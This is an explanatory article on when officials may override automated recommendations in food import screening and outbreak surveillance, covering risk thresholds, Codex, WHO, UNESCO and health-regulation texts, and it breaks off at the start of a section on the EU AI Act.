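# Human override of automated recommendations in food safety and public health

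## How automated recommendations enter food safety and public health decisions

In food safety and public health, human override is an official's decision to depart from software's recommendation, either by rejecting its proposal or by acting where it proposes nothing. The software scores shipments, ranks premises for inspection, flags possible outbreaks and, more recently, drafts text. The official works for a competent authority, the government body legally responsible for food control or public health.

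An automated recommendation is any software output that suggests what a food safety or public health official should do. The term is wider than "artificial intelligence". For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) screens imports with PREDICT, a rules engine. FDA reports in its privacy assessment, *OII Predictive Risk-based Evaluation for Dynamic Import Compliance Tracking* (2026), that the system does not use AI. An official who doubts a PREDICT score has much the same problem as one who doubts the output of a neural network.

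### The decisions

Most of these decisions are about what to inspect or investigate. Food law relies on official controls, which are the inspections, sampling, document checks and similar acts an authority uses to verify that a business complies. No authority can open every container or visit every kitchen, so someone has to choose which ones to check. *Needle in a Haystack*, a slide deck from FDA's food program, puts the number of shipment lines (items within an import entry) in 2023 at 15 million, 74 percent more than a decade earlier. City health departments make the same choice on a smaller scale with restaurants, and epidemiologists must decide whether a handful of similar illnesses is a cluster worth investigating or a coincidence.

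Other decisions come after someone has inspected the goods: whether to detain them, recall what shops have already sold, or warn the public. These are harder to reverse. An authority can release a detained lot a week later, but a public warning about a brand of spinach continues to affect the brand's reputation even if the spinach was safe.

When a product arrives at the US border, an FDA reviewer can release it, ask for more information, send it for examination or sampling, or request its detention, according to the agency's *Entry Review*. If the reviewer requests detention, the compliance branch takes a further look. The agency can still act after release if a problem appears. A check burdens the importer even when it finds no problem, because the agency holds the entry. According to FDA's *Examination & Sample Collection*, the importer learns of the check and the hold in the same notice.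 For fresh fruit, a few days of waiting can ruin a good part of the cargo.

### The kinds of output

The simplest output is a score, a number attached to a single case. Some scores are probabilities and others are percentiles, and the two are easy to confuse. *Artificial Intelligence for Food Safety* (2025), a review by van Meer, van der Velden and Takeuchi for the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), reports that FDA's newer import models estimate the probability that a sample violates the rules, on a scale from 0 to 1. A percentile instead ranks a case against others. A lot at the 98th percentile looks riskier than 98 percent of the other lots, but it can still be almost certainly fine if nearly all lots are fine.

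A ranking orders cases but does not determine how many of them deserve attention. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Balancing Risk and Time*, Rajane, Bindewald and colleagues rank the customs brokers who file import entries by combining each broker's predicted probability of failing an evaluation with the time since the broker's last evaluation. A broker with a good record can therefore still come up for evaluation if enough time has passed.

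An alarm comes from software that monitors a stream of reports and flags changes. The UK's Food Standards Agency runs a system called Signals that gathers food alerts from authorities around the world every 24 hours. Van Meer and colleagues describe how the team behind Signals noticed a growing number of alerts about *Listeria*, a dangerous bacterium, in enoki mushrooms and decided that the increase was meaningful. The UK had no reported outbreak, but the agency's sampling programme tested the mushrooms and found high levels of the bacterium.

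Classification assigns a case to a category. Italy's Istituto Zooprofilattico Sperimentale, a public veterinary laboratory network, trained models to infer from the genome of a *Listeria* sample which of seven kinds of food it came from. The first results on balanced American data were promising, but accuracy fell sharply on Italian samples. The team then reduced the categories to meat and not meat, and accuracy reached 85 percent. That is useful to an investigator with no other lead, but about one label in seven is still wrong, and the investigator can't tell which ones from the labels alone.

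Generated text is the newest kind of automated recommendation and differs most from the others. The Food Standards Agency receives 40,000 analytical test results a year as written reports, and it uses one of OpenAI's language models to turn them into tables. Phrases such as "No milk protein was detected" are difficult because losing one word reverses the finding. Smith and Molnar (2025), in *The Potential of Digitalization*, a background paper for the UN's industrial development agency, point out that an authority can test a prediction against what happened, whereas the risk of error is higher when a model creates content. They call such content a "statistically informed guess", a phrase from British government guidance. A draft may also lack a number that an official could compare with a limit, so the official has to check it against the laboratory report.

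Research on these tools focuses heavily on laboratory work. Of the 133 papers van Meer and colleagues reviewed, 115 dealt with scientific advice (a category that includes laboratory testing), 11 with other work of competent authorities, and only seven with inspection and border control, where an official is most likely to have to make a decision while a container waits.

### What a threshold does

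Turning a score into a recommendation requires someone to set a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case for action. To see the effect of moving the threshold, suppose 1,000 lots of food arrive, 50 of them in violation, and the system flags 100.

| | In violation | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

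Among 1,000 lots, 50 of which have violations, the system flags 100 and is right about 30 of them. It misses the other 20 violations, or 40 percent. Picking 100 lots at random would find about five violations, so the system finds six times as many for the same work. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the system classifies 91 percent of lots correctly, while one that never flagged anything would classify 95 percent correctly.

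Suppose the threshold is lowered so that the same system flags 300 lots and catches 45 of the violations (also invented figures). It now misses 10 percent of violations instead of 40. But 255 of the flagged lots, or 85 percent, are compliant and wait for a check they did not need. With a given model, an authority can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

Where should the line go? Let *p* be the probability that a lot is in violation, *L* the harm avoided by holding a lot that is, and *C* the cost of holding any lot at all. If the official releases the lot, the expected loss is *p × L*. If the official holds it, the cost is *C*, whatever the laboratory finds. So holding is the better choice when

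*p × L > C*, which is the same as *p > C / L*.

With *L* = $200,000 and *C* = $4,000, the official should hold every lot whose probability of violation is above 2 percent. Under this rule, an official can sensibly hold a lot that is 97 percent likely to be fine.

With these values, the looser threshold costs half as much in total. Flagging 100 lots costs $400,000 in holds and $4 million in missed violations, while flagging 300 costs $1.2 million in holds and $1 million in missed violations. The 200 extra checks find 15 violations, a rate of 7.5 percent, well above the 2 percent at which a check pays for itself. The rate among the 700 unflagged lots is about 0.7 percent, so the authority does better to release them without a check.

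The rule assumes that a check will find any violation present. If the test catches only four in five, the avoidable harm falls to $160,000 and the threshold rises to 2.5 percent. The rule also requires an actual probability, so an official cannot use a percentile instead. Finally, it does not account for staffing. An authority that can check only 100 lots has to stop at 100, however much harm the next lot might do, so its threshold depends on its budget as much as on the danger.

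The larger difficulty is that *L* and *C* are not in the data, so somebody has to put a value on an illness and on a delay. The harm from illness falls on whoever would have eaten the food, while the loss from a delay falls mostly on the importer. With the same model, the threshold rises to 10 percent if the goods are perishable and a hold costs $20,000. It drops to 0.2 percent if the lot is infant formula and the harm is $2 million, with the original holding cost. Choosing the threshold is therefore a policy decision about how much illness to risk for how much trade, even when it looks like a technical setting.

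FDA's practice supports this. Van Meer and colleagues report that for the agency's newer models, either the model picks the threshold from its training data or staff set it by hand, and the threshold varies with the hazard and the capacity to inspect. Letting the model choose still involves judgement, because any formula for the "best" balance has to weigh a missed violation against a needless check. *Final Admissibility*, a poster by Parcover, Konduri and colleagues that gives its authors' own views, explains that thresholds in the older rules-based tool differ by type of product, that staff review them once a year, and that they change only at the request of the directors of the product centers. The poster counts this as a weakness because thresholds become outdated. That is a fair criticism, but if the threshold is a policy choice, it is reasonable for a director who is accountable for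 the product to make it.

### Four ways to override

An official can depart from an automated recommendation by releasing what the system flagged. This is the case most people have in mind, and the most visible, because there is a flag on record and a person who set it aside. An official can also check what the system did not flag, which takes more initiative because nothing on the screen prompts it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, includes missing what the system left out.

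Changing the threshold overrides many recommendations at once, including ones the system has not yet made. Stopping the system altogether goes further, leaving officials with whatever method they used before. The power to do either usually belongs to more senior officials than the power to release a lot. An inspector may have full decision authority (the power to make the final choice) over a container but no say in why the system picked it.

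When a score looks wrong because the data behind it are wrong, a US reviewer can correct the entry and screen it again, as FDA's *Entry Screening Systems and Tools* describes, instead of overriding the score.

These distinctions matter for two phrases, "human in the loop" and "human oversight", that official documents often use interchangeably. With a human in the loop, no action follows from an automated recommendation until a person has decided on it. Human oversight is the wider duty to have people monitor a system, interpret its outputs, override them and stop it. PREDICT has a human in the loop for only part of its work. According to FDA, flagged lines go to a reviewer, while lines that PREDICT rates as relatively low risk go through without further review. The low-risk lines still get some oversight, because a branch of the agency manages the rules that decide which lines count as low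 risk. A promise that "a human always decides" may therefore be false for most shipments, even if it is true for every flagged one.

An official may also have the authority to decide but lack the information to do so. Smith and Molnar argue that because people make the final decision, they should be able to assess the recommendations they receive. An official who sees only a score of 0.8 can reject it but has no particular grounds for doing so.

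### Four outcomes

Each recommendation has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the official follows or overrides it and whether that decision is right or wrong. Following a recommendation is right if the held lot was in violation or the released lot was clean, and wrong if it leads to a needless hold or a missed violation. Overriding is right if the recommendation was mistaken and wrong if the recommendation was correct. "Right" and "wrong" here describe whether the decision matched the actual condition of the lot, not whether it was reasonable given what the official knew at the time.

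Counting these outcomes can mislead because some errors cost far more than others. In the invented example, suppose an experienced inspector releases 20 of the 100 flagged lots and 18 turn out to be clean. Nine out of ten of these overrides are right, but they save only $80,000 in holding costs and let through two violations that together cause $400,000 of harm, for a net loss of $320,000. If the same inspector also checks ten unflagged lots on a hunch and finds one violation, nine of those ten overrides are wrong. They still cost only $40,000 and avoid $200,000 of harm, for a net gain of $160,000.

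People are also more likely to learn of a needless hold than of a wrong release. When an official holds a lot, a laboratory result follows, and a needless check stays on record under the inspector's name. When an official releases a lot, usually nobody tests it, and a mistake comes to light only if people fall ill and somebody traces the illness back. To learn how good its overrides are, an authority has to test some released lots at random, and each of those tests takes the place of a check the model would have recommended elsewhere.

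### Who writes the international rules

Two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), are behind most international texts on food control. They set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex), which first met in 1963 and now has 189 members (188 countries and the European Union), according to Codex Alimentarius' *About Codex*. Codex adopts standards, guidelines and codes of practice on subjects ranging from pesticide residues to import inspection. All of them are voluntary. A country has to write them into its own laws or regulations before anyone can enforce them, according to Codex Alimentarius' *About Codex texts*.

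Codex standards are not binding in themselves, but trade law gives them weight. The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, which took effect with the founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, requires WTO members to base their food safety measures on international standards where these exist. For food safety, those are the Codex standards. A measure that conforms to them is considered necessary to protect health and presumed lawful. A government may be stricter if it has a scientific justification or a risk assessment that supports its chosen level of protection. If another member believes that a measure departing from the standard is hurting its exports, the government must explain its reasons on request.

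When melamine contaminated Chinese infant formula in 2008, there was no international limit for it, so countries applied zero tolerance to milk products and trade stalled. FAO and WTO's *Trade and Food Standards* (2017) counts 294,000 cases and six deaths, and 47 countries had received contaminated products. FAO and WHO convened experts in December 2008, and Codex adopted a limit in 2010.

The trade agreement covers inspection and certification requirements as well as the more familiar limits on contaminants, and it obliges members to follow set rules when they run control and inspection procedures. A Codex guideline on how authorities should use automated recommendations at the border could therefore matter in a trade dispute, although it is hard to predict how much weight a panel would give to guidance on how authorities work.

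## What Codex and FAO texts say about human oversight

The Codex project most likely to cover automated recommendations is a set of principles for digitalising national food control systems. The Codex committee on food import and export inspection and certification systems (CCFICS) began the work in September 2024. The principles are meant to be general, and the published mandate of the group drafting them mentions neither AI nor override.

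### The digitalisation principles

Australia proposed the work. According to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate on the 27th Session*, the other members generally supported it, and the committee asked the full Codex Commission to approve "high-level guiding principles". The United States did not oppose the proposal, but it worried that the committee was taking on new projects before finishing old ones. It also wanted any guidance to be general and not overly prescriptive, while still helping countries that were going digital.

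An electronic working group, which works online between sessions, was responsible for the drafting. Australia chaired it, with Canada, Jamaica, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom as co-chairs. Codex Alimentarius' *EWG Invitation* set February 2025 to March 2026 as the period for preparing a draft and required the group to take account of Australia's project document and the discussion in Cairns. Any Codex member or observer organisation could register experts, though the group worked only in English.

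AI came up at a side event in Cairns, where speakers from government and industry described how regulators and companies were using digital tools. Codex Alimentarius' *CAC48 / From Code to Codex* describes a later side event on AI in inspection, regulatory control and risk assessment, which the Saudi Food and Drug Authority hosted during the Commission's 48th session in Rome. Side events can show what members are interested in, but they don't produce Codex texts.

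The committee was due to take up the draft in Perth in October 2026, at a session that opened on 12 October and has since ended, according to Codex Alimentarius. A limited search did not find the draft, the members' comments or the session report, so it is unclear what the draft says about AI, human judgement, override or responsibility, or which step of the Codex procedure it has reached.

The principles were not an adopted Codex text when the Perth session closed, because a committee can only recommend a text and the Commission has to adopt it. The procedure has eight steps. After the Commission approves new work (Step 1), a group prepares a draft (Step 2), members comment on it (Step 3) and the committee discusses it (Step 4). The Commission can then adopt it provisionally (Step 5), which normally leads to another round of comments and committee discussion (Steps 6 and 7) before final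 adoption (Step 8). A draft can also be returned to an earlier step. In Cairns the committee sent its food fraud guidelines forward to Step 5 but returned two other texts, on traceability and on recognising other countries' controls as equivalent, to Step 2.

### How general the wording is likely to be

When the committee went through the food fraud guidelines paragraph by paragraph, it settled two disagreements by choosing simpler or broader wording. One was about a paragraph on "anti-food fraud culture". Canada suggested dropping the new term, and the committee agreed on simpler language. The other was about whether to name geographical indications (protected names such as Champagne) among the subjects the guidelines leave out. The committee decided to exclude intellectual property in general, and recorded in the session report, but not in the guidelines, that geographical indications are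 a type of intellectual property.

A clause on override would face the same pressure. If a draft required a senior inspector to approve every release of a flagged lot, a country with two inspectors at its main port might object that it has nobody senior to ask. A country that lets software clear low-risk goods might object to any implication that a person must look at each lot. To reach a compromise, delegates would move towards something like "appropriate human involvement", which nearly every country could claim its existing system satisfies.

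That is a drawback of keeping guidance general, although the American position is partly reasonable, because Codex members differ too much in staff, law and equipment for one text to specify which grade of official should decide. Guidance could still ask each competent authority to name the official who may override a recommendation, list acceptable grounds and keep a record of each override, while leaving the details to the authority. Both small and large countries could comply, and an outsider could check whether they had.

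Canada pointed out that traceability is a tool that does not make food safe by itself, and wanted the title of the revised traceability guidelines to make that clear. The principles could sensibly describe software the same way. But an official who is told that a score is "only a tool" still doesn't know whether she may override it and release a lot, or whether she will have to defend herself if she does.

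The committee proposed three other projects in Cairns, and DAFF, Australia's agriculture department, describes all four as work on information exchange and data. One, led by Brazil, deals with how electronic certificates present sanitary requirements. USDA reports that Brazil wanted to reduce repetition and inconsistency in the certificates and speed up clearance. This project bears indirectly on override. If software flags a shipment because two governments have worded the same requirement differently, an official who spots the mismatch has a good reason to reject the recommendation. Standard wording would prevent these false flags, so officials would not need to catch them.

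### The authority's duties and the official's powers

The Codex *Principles and Guidelines for National Food Control Systems* date from 2013, long before the digitalisation project. FAO's tool for assessing such systems, which is not a Codex text, sets out the control functions that competent authorities must exercise. These include controls on domestic, imported and exported food, monitoring along the food chain, surveillance of food-borne disease and the management of emergencies.

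These functions belong to the authority, whatever software it uses. If a model misses a run of contaminated shipments, the authority is still responsible for controlling imports, and it can't hand that responsibility to the company that sold it the model. This gives the authority a reason to keep the power to override and stop the system, but doesn't settle how to divide that power internally. The authority could perform the same functions whether it lets every inspector depart from a score, reserves that decision for a supervisor, or allows inspectors to add checks but not cancel them.

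Letting inspectors add checks but not remove them has some appeal, because an extra check usually does less harm than a missed violation. But the total keeps growing unless someone else can remove checks. With a fixed number of staff, each added check displaces one that the model recommended, so the inspector in effect cancels a recommendation without saying so. An authority that adopts this rule should still record which checks it dropped.

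### Appeals against rejected food

Codex has also begun work on appeals, which let someone outside the authority contest a decision, whereas an override starts inside it. At the Cairns meeting, India proposed guidance on appeals when a country rejects imported food, arguing that fair trade needs a uniform mechanism. The committee agreed to ask for the Commission's approval and, if the Commission approves, to set up a working group chaired by India, with Nigeria, Australia, Chile and Kenya as co-chairs.

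The WTO's agreement on food safety measures requires members to have a procedure for reviewing complaints about how they run their checks, and to take corrective action when a complaint is justified. It does not specify how an appeal should work, so the Codex guidance can address that.

According to USDA, members noted that many appeals concern laboratory and sampling protocols, so the guidance may have to cover them. Members also wanted it to address preventive action and ways of handling information from competent authorities, and to include the exporting country among those who can appeal. The United States was concerned that importing countries would have to spend time on spurious appeals.

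Letting the exporting country appeal could matter a good deal where software selects which shipments to stop. An exporter sees only what happened to its own goods, so it can hardly tell whether it was unlucky or the rule was badly set. A government that hears from all its exporters might notice that the importing country keeps stopping one product from one region and finding nothing wrong. It could then question the rule as well as the individual decision. It is unclear whether the guidance would allow this, because it covers rejected shipments and most of these would eventually have gone through.

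This limits how far appeals can correct automated recommendations in general. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented lots, the system flagged 100. If the authority tests every flagged lot and the test is always right, it rejects 30 lots, whose importers can appeal but should lose. It releases the other 70, which are compliant, after a delay, so their importers have no rejection to appeal. The 20 violations that the system missed go straight to market, and their importers have no reason to complain. An appeals process for rejected food therefore corrects none of the system's 90 mistakes, which are the 70 false alarms and the 20 missed violations.

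Members' experience suggests that many appeals concern laboratory mistakes. When an appeal corrects a false laboratory result, the authority learns about its laboratory but little about whether the score was good, because a test can go wrong even when the flag was well founded.

An appeal would concern the software more directly when an official rejects a shipment based on its documents and score, without a test. The reviewer would need to know what the system recommended, what data it used, and what the official added. If the file contains only the word "rejected", the reviewer can't tell whether the official examined the recommendation or just accepted it. A record of the official's reasons would help even when the official followed the software, but authorities that ask for reasons only when an official overrides it won't have that record.

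The committee recommended making the guidance an annex to one of two existing Codex guidelines, either the one on how countries exchange information about rejected food or the one on import control systems. The import control guideline looks like the better place if the aim is to improve the original decision, because officials who design an import system would find the appeals guidance with the rest of the advice on running one. An annex to the information exchange guideline would put more emphasis on what governments tell each other after a rejection.

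### FAO's review of AI

FAO's 2025 report by van Meer and colleagues deals directly with AI. It reviews published research, includes case studies from food agencies, and carries a disclaimer that the views in it are those of its authors. A government could cite it as evidence in a trade dispute, but following its advice would not create the presumption of lawfulness that comes with following Codex standards.

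The review, published in October 2025, covers literature up to April 2024. The gap may not matter much for older methods, such as models that predict which shipments will fail a test. It matters more for software that drafts text, which has changed quickly since then. An authority deciding whether officials can safely rely on such drafts needs newer evidence.

Few of the review's papers concerned inspection and border control, so it also had little published research on the official who must decide whether to hold a container. Studies of how accurately a model identifies bacteria can help in choosing a laboratory method, but they can't show whether an inspector under time pressure will notice a wrong recommendation, or whether her manager will support her when she rejects it.

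Smith and Molnar come closer to the inspector's position when they argue that officials should be able to assess the recommendations they receive. Officials need information to do this, and it can give them a specific reason to override a recommendation. For example, an inspector may see that a supplier's high score rests on old violations and know that the supplier has since replaced its plant. Smith and Molnar do not establish whether she has the authority to act on that reason.

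### What a usable rule would contain

Asking for human involvement is different from giving an official the power to override. A hypothetical port authority might grant that power with this rule: "The duty inspector may release a flagged lot if the entry data were wrong or if new evidence lowers the risk. The inspector records the score, the evidence and the reason before release." The rule identifies the decision-maker, limits the grounds for release and requires a record that a supervisor or an appeal body can examine.

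This rule covers only the release of flagged lots, so an inspector who distrusts a low score would need a separate power to check an unflagged lot. It also doesn't specify who can change the threshold or switch the system off. People could disagree about how much evidence is enough to show that "new evidence lowers the risk." The inspector could compare the revised probability with the authority's threshold, but only if the score is a probability and she knows the threshold.

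None of the Codex work described above has yet produced public wording this specific. The appeals proposal comes closest, because members have at least discussed who may contest a decision and what the disputes are usually about. However, it concerns people outside the authority, so an inspector's power to reject a recommendation must still come from national law or her employer.

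## What WHO and UNESCO texts and the health regulations reserve for people

WHO's guidance on AI calls for clinicians to be able to override an AI system's decisions, while the published Codex work has not yet dealt directly with override. WHO wrote this with a doctor and a patient in mind, and an official who decides for a whole population is in a different position. The International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which governments report dangerous outbreaks, do cover such officials, but they date from 2005 and do not specify what software may contribute.

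### WHO's 2021 guidance

WHO published its guidance in 2021 with the help of 20 experts in fields including medicine, law and technology. A focus group that WHO shares with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency, approved the guidance a year later, so the same text is also available as ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). WHO wrote it mainly for health ministries, and it is not binding.

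The first of WHO's six principles is to protect human autonomy. In health care, it takes this to mean people should "remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". Oversight can vary with the risk but must always be meaningful. People might decide whether to use AI for a particular decision, or vary how much discretion the human has. Developers might also build systems that rank several options instead of giving one answer. Ranking would suit outbreak work, since an investigator who sees five possible food sources has a reason to compare them. It helps less at a port, where the choice is often just whether to hold or release a lot.

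WHO calls for people to keep "full control", but in the same guidance it accepts that a machine may perform a well-defined task better than a person, and that leaving the task to people can then cause avoidable illness and death. The two positions are compatible only if control means being able to intervene rather than deciding every case.

WHO's method for keeping a system under control is "human warranty", an idea that also appears in a revision of France's bioethics law. Patients and clinicians evaluate the technology during development and again once it is in use. They discuss the critical points with the designers, and people supervise the algorithm at those points. Regulators or other supervisory authorities should ultimately validate this work.

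Human warranty checks the system but gives no one power over individual cases. A food authority could apply it by having inspectors review the model's threshold for flagging lots before launch and then testing a random sample of unflagged lots every month. If the tests showed the model was missing violations in shellfish, the authority could retrain it or lower the shellfish threshold. It is unclear who would take the patients' place. Consumer groups could, but consumers know much less about what is in their food than patients know about their symptoms.

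When a doctor and a machine disagree, WHO also describes them as two competent experts who can't reason with each other, and it sees no way to combine their decisions. If the doctor ignores the machine, it has added little, but if she accepts its answer, she may lose authority and become less accountable.

That is too pessimistic for a system that produces a probability. Suppose a model estimates an 8 percent chance that a food lot is in violation, and the inspector then receives a clean laboratory result that was not available to the model. The test misses one violation in five and never gives a false alarm. Of 1,000 such lots, 80 are in violation and 16 of those pass the test, as do all 920 compliant lots, for a total of 936 passes. The chance that this lot is in violation is therefore 16 in 936, or 1.7 percent, which is below the 2 percent at which a hold was worthwhile in the earlier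 example. The inspector can release the lot without concluding that the model was wrong.

She also has to know which data went into the score. If the model had already used the laboratory result, she would be counting the same evidence twice. WHO recommends that health ministries specify what information a clinician needs to judge an AI result independently. A food authority could do the same for its inspectors.

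### Responsibility in the guidance

WHO argues against holding clinicians solely accountable for what an AI system recommends. They don't control the recommendations, may not understand how the system reaches them, and may not have chosen to use the system. The same reasons apply to an inspector whose agency bought the software. WHO still wants clinicians to bear some accountability, because otherwise they might approve recommendations without checking them. When a whole health system adopts a tool, accountability may rest with the government agency or institution that selected, validated and deployed it.

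This is a sensible division, but when many people build, buy and use a system, it is also possible that no one will be held responsible. To prevent this, WHO suggests a no-fault model in which everyone involved in developing and deploying the technology is responsible, regardless of their intent or control over the outcome. This might help victims obtain compensation, although liability for harm depends on national law. The model is harder to justify for individual officials, because an inspector without the power to override the system would share responsibility for a violation she could not have stopped. It suits companies and agencies better, because they can change the system.

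### Outbreaks and WHO's later guidance

The 2021 guidance covers surveillance and outbreak response as well as clinical care. One of its examples is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from internet searches. The early estimates were relatively accurate, but the system overestimated flu between 2011 and 2013 because nobody had retrained it as people's search habits changed. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, forecasters used AI with mistaken assumptions about how the virus was spreading. WHO concludes that an emergency does not justify using unproven technology.

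WHO proposes evaluating the tools to address such failures. Evaluation may improve the alarms, but an authority still has to decide who can dismiss one. For government use more generally, WHO recommends that agencies assess a system's impact before selecting it and regularly afterwards. It also wants the public to take part in decisions about adopting systems, so that civil servants and companies do not decide alone.

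Privacy International, one of WHO's outside reviewers, calls the guidance thorough in *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance* but says it should do more to challenge the assumption that AI will bring benefits. This matters for override because an agency can most easily reject a system before buying it and reorganising staff around it.

WHO has since published guidance on regulation (2023) and on large multimodal models (2025), according to BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health*. The expert group that prepared the regulatory guidance discussed documentation, risk management, data quality and clinical validation, among other topics. WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* also lists a framework for developers and researchers on generating evidence for AI-based medical devices.

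Large multimodal models are generative systems that work with several kinds of data, such as text and images. MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* reports that WHO made more than 40 recommendations and identified five broad uses: clinical care, use by patients, clerical work, medical education, and research. Drafting a public warning would fit best under clerical work, although a mistake in a warning could affect far more people than a mistake in one patient's notes.

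Governments have the primary responsibility for setting standards for these models, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*. WHO suggests, for example, that governments offer developers public computing power and data in exchange for following ethical principles. A health department that drafts warnings with such a model is both a user and part of the government that sets the standards. It therefore needs an internal rule on who checks the draft and who can refuse to publish it.

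### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations assign decisions about international emergencies to particular bodies and the final decision to one person. Governments amended the regulations at the World Health Assembly on 1 June 2024, after difficult negotiations over financing, equity and compliance. WHO (2024) notified governments of the amendments that September, and they took effect a year later.

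The process starts in the state where an event occurs. The state assesses the event with a decision instrument in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which asks four main questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment of an event if the answer to any two of the four questions in Annex 2 is yes. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification.

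WHO's Director-General determines whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern. A committee of outside experts advises, but the Director-General makes the final decision. In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency even though the committee had not reached a consensus. The 2024 amendments added a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, which the Director-General also determines.

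An automated alarm can prompt the state's assessment and supply some of the evidence. Suppose software detects 12 *Listeria* infections in a month when three would be normal. The increase suggests a serious and unexpected event, which would mean two yes answers, but an official first has to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a laboratory clearing a backlog or a new test that finds more cases. To judge the risk of international spread, she also needs to know what the patients ate and whether the producer exports it.

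The Regulations require the state to make the assessment but leave it considerable freedom in how to do so. A health ministry could let software propose answers to all four questions and would still be responsible for the notification. The final step leaves less room for automation because the Regulations assign that decision to the Director-General, who can consider a forecast as part of the evidence but has to judge what it means.

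A decision can come weeks after an alarm. According to ITU, HealthMap, an online data-mining tool, issued a short bulletin about a new pneumonia in Wuhan at the end of December 2019. WHO's Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. In between, officials had to establish what the disease was and how it spread, since neither could be determined from the bulletin.

A wrongly dismissed alarm is harder to notice. The 24-hour limit starts when the state assesses the event, not when the software raises an alarm. States must be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, but an alarm that an analyst closes as noise may never become such a report. Nobody outside the ministry would then know about the override. The Regulations partly remedy this by letting WHO use information from other sources, including its own open-source epidemic intelligence system, and ask the state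 to verify it.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adopted in November 2021, covers AI in general, and member states apply it voluntarily. UNESCO recommends that "final human determination should apply" where a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or possibly a matter of life and death. It accepts that people may cede control to AI in limited contexts because the system is effective, but the choice to do so remains theirs, and as a rule they should not cede life-and-death decisions.

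Read literally, this rule could require a person to approve every release of food. An authority can reverse a hold, but not a release once people have eaten the food, and contaminated food sometimes kills. Reviewing FDA's 15 million shipment lines for 2023 at one minute each would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 people working 1,800 hours each. A minute is too short to find out much about a shipment, and ten minutes each would take about 1,400 people.

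Under a more workable reading, a senior official decides which low-risk goods can go through without review, and answers for that decision. FDA's use of PREDICT is close to this, because people manage the rules that let lower-risk lines through. But it is debatable whether a system that clears a large share of a country's food imports is still a "limited" context.

UNESCO also wants states to ensure that they can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities", which rules out blaming the software. But a state could meet this requirement by naming the ministry, without identifying the inspector, her supervisor or whoever set the threshold. That may be fairer to the inspector, who often had the least influence over the system. The ministry should still record who decided what, or it will have trouble learning from its mistakes. Individual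 officials can also be responsible, because UNESCO assigns responsibility according to each actor's role and counts the system's users as actors.

The most specific provision on correcting decisions, listed under transparency, is that people should have access to the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and be able to make submissions to a designated staff member who can review and correct it. A restaurant owner could use this procedure if an inspector closed her kitchen based on a score. Like an appeal against rejected food, it would do little for customers who fell ill because the system failed to flag a kitchen.

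An agency might avoid both the WHO and the UNESCO texts by arguing that its software is not AI. FDA, for example, does not consider PREDICT to be AI. UNESCO's description of AI emphasises a capacity to learn, which a fixed set of rules lacks, although it also includes machine reasoning. WHO counts expert systems as AI, which often consist of rules written by people. A government that adopts these principles would do better to apply them to all automated recommendations.

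### From one patient to a population

WHO convened its expert group in September 2019 to address the growing use of AI in health care. Many of the protections in the resulting guidance depend on a clinician being able to inform and consult a patient. For example, WHO recommends that patients be able to refuse AI technologies. Shoppers can't refuse the software that cleared a bag of spinach, and a food safety authority could hardly run a separate inspection system for people who object.

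Public consultation before an authority adopts a system is the nearest substitute for consent. WHO also wants public health agencies to publish how they decided to adopt the system, what its limits are and how they will evaluate it. These steps can give a threshold some legitimacy, but they make overrides harder to justify. A doctor who departs from a recommendation can explain why and ask the patient to agree, but an inspector who departs from a threshold after public consultation can't ask the public again, so she needs grounds that the authority accepted in advance.

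She also has to weigh competing interests. The importer can call her to complain about the hold, while the people who might fall ill don't know the lot exists. Complaints are therefore likely to push her towards release more often than towards an extra check. The principle of autonomy doesn't help much, because it is unclear whose autonomy she should protect. The earlier comparison of expected harm with the cost of a hold at least includes both sides' interests.

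A patient can also catch a system's mistake, for example by saying that she is allergic to the drug it recommends. People who buy contaminated food usually don't know it is contaminated until they are ill, so an authority has to rely instead on sampling, complaints from the public and reports from doctors, some of which arrive too late to prevent the first illnesses.

In an outbreak, waiting for better evidence can cause harm. Suppose software links 20 illnesses a day to one brand of spinach, and investigators think there is a 30 percent chance the link is right. A laboratory can settle the question in two days. If a warning would prevent these illnesses, waiting would lead to an expected 12 more illnesses (0.3 × 20 × 2), or $60,000 at $5,000 each. An immediate warning has a 70 percent chance of harming an innocent grower. If that harm is $1 million, the expected cost is $700,000. On these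 invented figures, the official should wait.

If there are 300 illnesses a day, the expected cost of waiting rises to $900,000, and she should issue the warning at once, even though there is still a 70 percent chance that the grower is innocent. She has no time to consult the public about how much an illness or a grower's reputation is worth, so the authority needs to settle those values before an outbreak. It also needs to decide in advance who can issue a warning before the laboratory has finished its work.

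## What European law and technical standards require of the overseer

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty, while governments follow the WHO and UNESCO texts voluntarily. The duty covers only high-risk systems, the categories of AI subject to the Act's strictest requirements. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must build it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, must assign suitable people to oversee it.

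Most software for choosing food inspections falls outside the high-risk categories, so these duties seldom apply to food inspectors, though they do apply to hospitals that use AI to rank emergency patients. Food inspectors rely more on EU food control law, which has a short provision for overriding a computer's choice of which consignment to check.

### The five abilities in Article 14

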